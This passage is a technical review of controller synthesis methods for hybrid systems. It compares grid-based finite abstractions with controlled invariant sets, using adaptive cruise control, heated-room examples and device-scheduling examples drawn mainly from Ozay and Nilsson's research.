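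Even with a better encoding, the main obstacle is that the size of a grid-based model grows at least exponentially with the dimension d, while a d-dimensional linear law of motion takes only d² numbers to write down. BDDs also have a poor worst case. With n bits for a cell and m for a mode, the paper's bound on the time for one predecessor computation is of the order of 2³ⁿ⁺²ᵐ. Actual computations rarely take nearly that long, but their speed depends on a good order of the bits, and finding the best order is computationally hard.

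Nilsson, Ozay and Lindvall Bulancea provide *ARCS*, a public MATLAB toolbox that handles polynomial laws of motion with a finite set of modes and box-shaped regions. Its BDD operations run in C. At the time of the 2018 paper, it did not yet reuse the previous round's solution, so it solved each round's game from the start. According to its page, the toolbox is still in development, and the remaining work includes tests for the dual algorithms, the control strategies and the candidate sets. The dual algorithms compute losing sets, so a proof of impossibility from ARCS relies on code for which its developers still wanted more tests.

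Progress groups scale poorly when there are many control choices. In *Fuel Cell Thermal Management*, Yang, Karnik, Ozay and their colleagues ran into this problem with a model that had five state variables and four control inputs, three of them continuous. Dividing the continuous inputs into steps produced so many actions that the existing method for computing progress groups became impractical. They instead used groups that cover several actions at once and allow different actions in different states.

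## Computational cost and the use of invariant sets

The number of points in a grid is the product of the numbers of points along its axes, so each added variable multiplies the total, which computer scientists call state explosion. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed or at a safe distance behind the car ahead, needs three variables: the car's speed, the gap and the lead car's speed. If the car's speed ranges from 0 to 35 metres per second, the gap from 0 to 200 metres and the lead car's speed from 0 to 20 metres per second, a grid with a spacing of 0.5 has 71 × 401 × 41 points, or about 1.17 million. A fourth variable with 71 values would increase this to about 83 million, and the program has to compute the possible next states for every control input at every point.

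Refinement still needs small cells near the edge of the winning set, and in d dimensions that edge is generally a surface of d − 1 dimensions. Covering it with cells of width η takes on the order of (1/η)ᵈ⁻¹ cells, compared with (1/η)ᵈ for a uniform grid. Refinement therefore saves only about one dimension if the procedure has to locate the whole edge precisely.

### Invariant sets without a partition

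The shrinking computation for □B, with V₁ = B and Vₖ₊₁ = B ∩ Pre(Vₖ), also works directly on the continuous state space. Each Vₖ is then a region described by inequalities rather than a list of cells. If the computation reaches a fixed point, the result is the largest controlled invariant set in B.

For the heated room, B is the band from 20 to 21.5 degrees. With the heater on, the next temperature is 0.95x + 1.5, which stays in the band if x is at most 21.05. With the heater off, it is 0.95x + 0.5, which stays in the band if x is at least 20.53. Together the two ranges cover the band, so V₂ = B and the computation stops after one step. We can therefore establish that the whole band is invariant without dividing it into cells.

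The computation does not always stop. For example, if the law is x' = 2x with no control and B is the interval [−1, 1], then V₂ is [−1/2, 1/2], V₃ is [−1/4, 1/4], and so on. Only the point 0 stays in B forever, but every interval in the sequence also contains other points. Stopping early therefore produces a set that is too large and not invariant. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) gives this lack of finite termination as the main reason exact computation is difficult even for linear systems.

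Alternatively, one can start with a small invariant set, such as an equilibrium, and add predecessors. Every intermediate set is invariant, so the user can stop at any time, though the result may be smaller than the largest invariant set.

In a switched system, Pre(V) is a union with one piece for each mode, so k steps can produce up to Nᵏ pieces for N modes, even without disturbances. In the heated-room example the pieces merge into one interval, but in higher dimensions a union of regions with flat faces is usually not convex and has no equally simple description.

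### Both methods on one cruise controller

Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2016), in *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared invariant sets with a finite abstraction on the three-variable problem. Ozay was one of the nine authors. The model is

m dv/dt = F − f₀ − f₁v − f₂v²
dh/dt = v_L − v
dv_L/dt = a_L

where m is the car's mass, v its speed, h the gap and v_L the lead car's speed. The f terms are rolling and air resistance. The lead car's acceleration a_L is a disturbance between −0.97 and 0.65 metres per second squared. The controller chooses the net force F of engine and brakes, within comfort limits of −0.3 and 0.2 times the car's weight. It thus has a continuous range of inputs, unlike the controller of a switched system, and the only switching comes from other cars that enter or leave the lane.

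The requirement translates an international standard for cruise control into LTL. The force limits always apply. In one regime, the gap is large enough for the car to travel at the desired speed of 25 metres per second, and it must eventually keep to that speed. In the other regime, the time headway h/v must never fall below 1 second and must eventually stay at 1.4 seconds. Each goal has the form □Mᵢ → ◇□Gᵢ, so it applies only if the car stays in regime Mᵢ forever. Neither the standard nor the formula covers a car that keeps switching regimes forever. Writing the formula also exposed an ambiguity, because "maintaining" a speed can mean not exceeding it or staying close to it. The computing times below are for the first reading.

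Nilsson and colleagues represented the invariant sets as polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces. This method requires a linear law of motion, so they treated the nonlinear part of the air resistance as a force that the controller cancels, and reserved part of the force limit for it. If they linearised around the middle of the speed range, the reserve would be about 133 newtons, or 5% of the maximum driving force. To compute a predecessor set, their program sets up the inequalities that define the polyhedron of all safe pairs of state and force, then projects that polyhedron onto the states.

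The finite abstraction came from PESSOA, a MATLAB toolbox by Mazo, Davitian and Tabuada. PESSOA uses a uniform grid, here with a spacing of 0.5, and does not refine it. Its running times therefore do not measure the refinement procedure of Nilsson and Ozay, which was not run on this problem in the study.

PESSOA took 70 hours to build the abstraction, 5 minutes to solve the safety part of the game and 18 hours to solve the rest. The polyhedral method took 1 minute and 50 seconds on the same kind of computer, a 3.4 GHz iMac. *Preliminary Results on Correct-by-Construction Control Software Synthesis for Adaptive Cruise Control* (Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues, 2014) made an earlier comparison that needed only two variables because it assumed a lead car at a constant 12 metres per second.

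| | Variables | Grid points | Invariant sets | PESSOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2 | 42,671 | about 0.04 seconds | 56.1 seconds |
| 2016 | 3 | 1,167,311 | 110 seconds | about 88 hours |

The 2016 grid had 27 times as many points, but both methods took more than a thousand times as long. The method using invariant sets was far faster in both years. The problem also suited it, because the law was nearly linear and the computation for the full requirement converged in a single step.

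Nilsson and colleagues list advantages of both methods. A computation on a finite model always ends, while one on continuous sets may not. PESSOA handles nonlinear laws directly and accepts target regions of any shape, whereas the polyhedral steps need heavy computation when regions are non-convex. But if a parameter such as the car's mass changes, PESSOA has to build the whole abstraction again. The polyhedral method needs only another short run, so the designer can try several assumptions. For example, the set of states the controller could handle became visibly smaller when the lead car was allowed to brake at 3 metres per second squared and drive at up to 35 metres per second. The polyhedral controller also chooses its force by optimisation, so it can include soft objectives such as staying near the desired speed, which PESSOA could not handle at the time.

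Both controllers met the requirement in CarSim, an industrial simulator whose car model has more than 30 continuous states. In the test, a new car cut in 30 metres ahead and then slowed down.

Either result can also supervise an existing controller whose inner workings are unknown. At each step, the supervisor picks the force that is safe in the current state and whose effect is closest to that of the old controller's force. Nilsson and colleagues tried this with a simple proportional controller, which on its own violated both the force limits and the minimum headway. The supervisor corrected it during the critical phase and then returned control, although the PESSOA version switched back and forth for about six seconds first. This scheme enforces only the safety part of the requirement, so it doesn't guarantee that the car reaches its desired speed or headway.

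### Whether cost caused a change of method

The dates of Ozay's papers do not support the explanation these times suggest, that she gave up abstraction for invariant sets because abstraction was too slow. According to her list of *Publications*, the first cruise-control comparison appeared at the Los Angeles conference of December 2014, where she and Nilsson also presented the refinement procedure. Work on refinement continued until at least 2018, two years after PESSOA's 88 hours appeared in print.

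Nilsson and Ozay also did not regard invariant sets as a general way to avoid heavy computation. In *Control Synthesis for Permutation-Symmetric High-Dimensional Systems With Counting Constraints*, they note (2017) that methods on continuous sets, like grid abstractions, "blow up" in high dimensions because the sets become too computationally demanding to represent.

The heavy computation required to find invariant sets motivated the later work on them. Anevlavis, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Invariant Sets*, start from two defects of the classical iteration, which scales poorly and is not guaranteed to terminate. They do not offer their method as a replacement for finite abstractions. Zexiang Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Structure in Safety Control*, a doctoral thesis that Ozay supervised, names scalability and conservativeness as the obstacles. By his account, leading methods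 in discrete time could barely handle more than five state variables, and those in continuous time at most ten.

Liu's thesis is about safety, which means keeping the system in a given set forever. The refinement procedure also covers goals that the system must reach or visit repeatedly, so a faster method for safety does not make the procedure redundant.

### Invariant sets in closed form

Anevlavis, Zexiang Liu, Ozay and Tabuada avoid the iteration altogether. Their method applies to linear systems in discrete time,

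x' = Ax + Bu + Ew

where u is the control input and w a disturbance, and where flat faces bound the safe set of states and inputs. If the system is controllable, a suitable feedback changes A into a matrix with Aᵛ = 0 for some number of steps ν. After ν steps the system has then forgotten its initial state, and its position depends only on the last ν inputs and disturbances.

Next, they consider input sequences with τ free inputs followed by a repeating cycle of length λ. The set of possible positions then eventually repeats too, so checking the constraints for the first ν + τ + λ steps is enough. This gives a finite list of linear inequalities in the state x and the planned inputs. The solutions form an implicit invariant set, and its projection onto the states is an ordinary invariant set.

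Suppose the heater had a dial, with power u between 0 and 1, so that x' = 0.95x + 0.5 + u. Consider plans that bring the room to a temperature c in one step and hold it there. Holding c takes a power of 0.05c − 0.5, which is between 0.5 and 0.575 in the target band and so within the limits. The remaining conditions are

20 ≤ x ≤ 21.5, 20 ≤ c ≤ 21.5, 0 ≤ c − 0.95x − 0.5 ≤ 1

and these inequalities describe the implicit set, a region in the plane of pairs (x, c). Every x in the band has a suitable c, so the projection is again the whole band. The controller need not follow such a plan. It may use any power that leads to a temperature for which a suitable c exists.

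The example also shows why the method does not carry over directly to an on/off heater. The method's plans rely on roughly half power, which such a heater does not have.

Without disturbances, the method is complete, meaning that it finds a nonempty invariant set whenever the safe set contains one. If the safe set also has an equilibrium in its interior, the result approaches the largest invariant set exponentially fast as τ grows. With disturbances, the guarantee is weaker because the plan fixes all inputs in advance and cannot adjust them to the disturbances. The result converges to a bound that may be smaller than the largest invariant set, and the size of this gap was still unknown in 2021.

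In a test with four state variables and inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the computed set had 99.7% of the largest invariant set's volume for disturbances of up to 0.10 and 91.8% for 0.25, but only 10.5% for 0.30. At 0.35 the method found no invariant set, although one existed.

Anevlavis and colleagues report computation times of less than half a second for a system with 200 state variables and a safe set with 400 inequalities, and about five seconds for 100 variables and 10,000 inequalities. (Liu's thesis gives a limit of 3 seconds for 200 variables.) With disturbances, they handled up to 20 variables. A standard toolbox that iterates towards the largest set did not finish within several hours for seven or more variables.

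These times are for the implicit set. Projecting it can still take a lot of computation, but a supervisor can avoid the projection by solving a small optimisation problem at each step. Computation becomes slow again when the safe set is not convex. In a simulation of a robot that maps unknown surroundings, each step took 2.87 seconds on average to compute, while the robot's model advanced by only 0.1 seconds. A real robot would have to compute each step much faster to use this controller at that rate.

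Liu's thesis extends the approach in several ways. One chapter lets the plan react to disturbances, which makes the sets larger. Another handles delayed inputs. A delay normally adds variables for every input that has not yet taken effect, but Liu shows that the largest invariant set can be derived from that of a system without the delay.

The thesis also treats switched linear systems in which the environment chooses the mode and the controller receives some warning. In one example, a road's slope switches among three ranges, each with its own law of motion, and a car's sensors detect the next slope in advance. Liu records the possible mode changes and their warning times in a finite automaton and uses it to compute the states from which the system can stay safe.

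*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the largest invariant set as hard to compute for nonlinear systems with limited inputs. Another option is to propose a set and prove that it is invariant. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) does this in a formal logic, with adaptive cruise control as an example. The proof only has to show that a suitable input always exists, so it does not need a particular controller.

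### Keeping the finite model small

Other researchers, and Ozay herself, kept the finite abstraction and looked for ways to limit its size. In their 2017 paper, Nilsson and Ozay use symmetry. Their application is a large collection of air conditioners, water heaters and refrigerators, each of which must stay within its own temperature range. The electricity company also wants the number of running devices to stay between two limits. Such a limit is a counting constraint:

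number of devices whose state and mode lie in X ≤ R

Since the devices are nearly identical, it does not matter which of them are running, so it is enough to abstract a single device and count the devices in each cell. For 100 heated rooms with three regions each, a model that tracks every room separately has 3¹⁰⁰ states, a 48-digit number. A model that only counts the rooms in each region has 5,151 states.

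The counts change by linear equations, so an integer linear program can search for a schedule. The schedule steers the devices onto cycles of the abstraction, where the counts repeat and the limits hold forever. As in the implicit invariant sets, eventually periodic behaviour reduces infinitely many conditions to finitely many. Nilsson and Ozay demonstrate the method on a system with 10,000 dimensions and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ modes. However, each schedule applies only to one given initial condition and is not a feedback rule. The method also assumes that, without disturbances, two copies of a device under the same mode approach each other over time. Ozay used invariant sets for the same application in a 2022 preprint with Mathieu, which *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) cites.

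In *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications*, Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018) use several grids of different coarseness and compute transitions only where the search needs them. Coarser grids have longer time steps, so a cell is less likely to have a transition to itself. Nilsson and Ozay handle these loops with progress groups instead. On an example with obstacles, the lazy algorithm used coarse cells almost everywhere and ran twice as fast as its predecessor, which could use coarse cells only if they formed an invariant set on their own.

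Hsu and colleagues attribute the same weakness to the refinement method of Nilsson and his co-authors. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 2018 version of the method, which keeps large and small cells in one model and solves a single game on all of them, so a large cell can be winning because it leads to small winning cells.

A third approach, which Ozay takes in *A Compositional Approach to Modular Cyber-Physical Control System Design*, is to split the system and its requirement into parts, synthesise a controller for each part and guarantee that the combination is correct. This keeps the abstractions small, but Nilsson and Ozay observed in 2017 that such methods usually need the decomposition to be given and the parts to interact only weakly.

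Recent work still has to trade precision against computation time. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) explains that a finer grid permits more control actions but takes longer to compute. No algorithm can solve the temporal-logic control problem for all nonlinear systems, so a method that must never be wrong has to lose some precision. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) studies models with several resolutions. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) focuses on systems whose trajectories preserve an order between states, as when a room that starts warmer stays warmer under the same heating.

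Ozay's current project combines the two lines of work. It runs at Michigan from May 2025 to April 2028, funded by the US National Science Foundation. According to its abstract on CPS-VO, a website for research on cyber-physical systems, the project represents complex nonlinear laws by collections of local linear ones. It will define an ordering of these representations so that a program can refine them where it needs more accuracy, and it will develop new implicit invariant sets for them.
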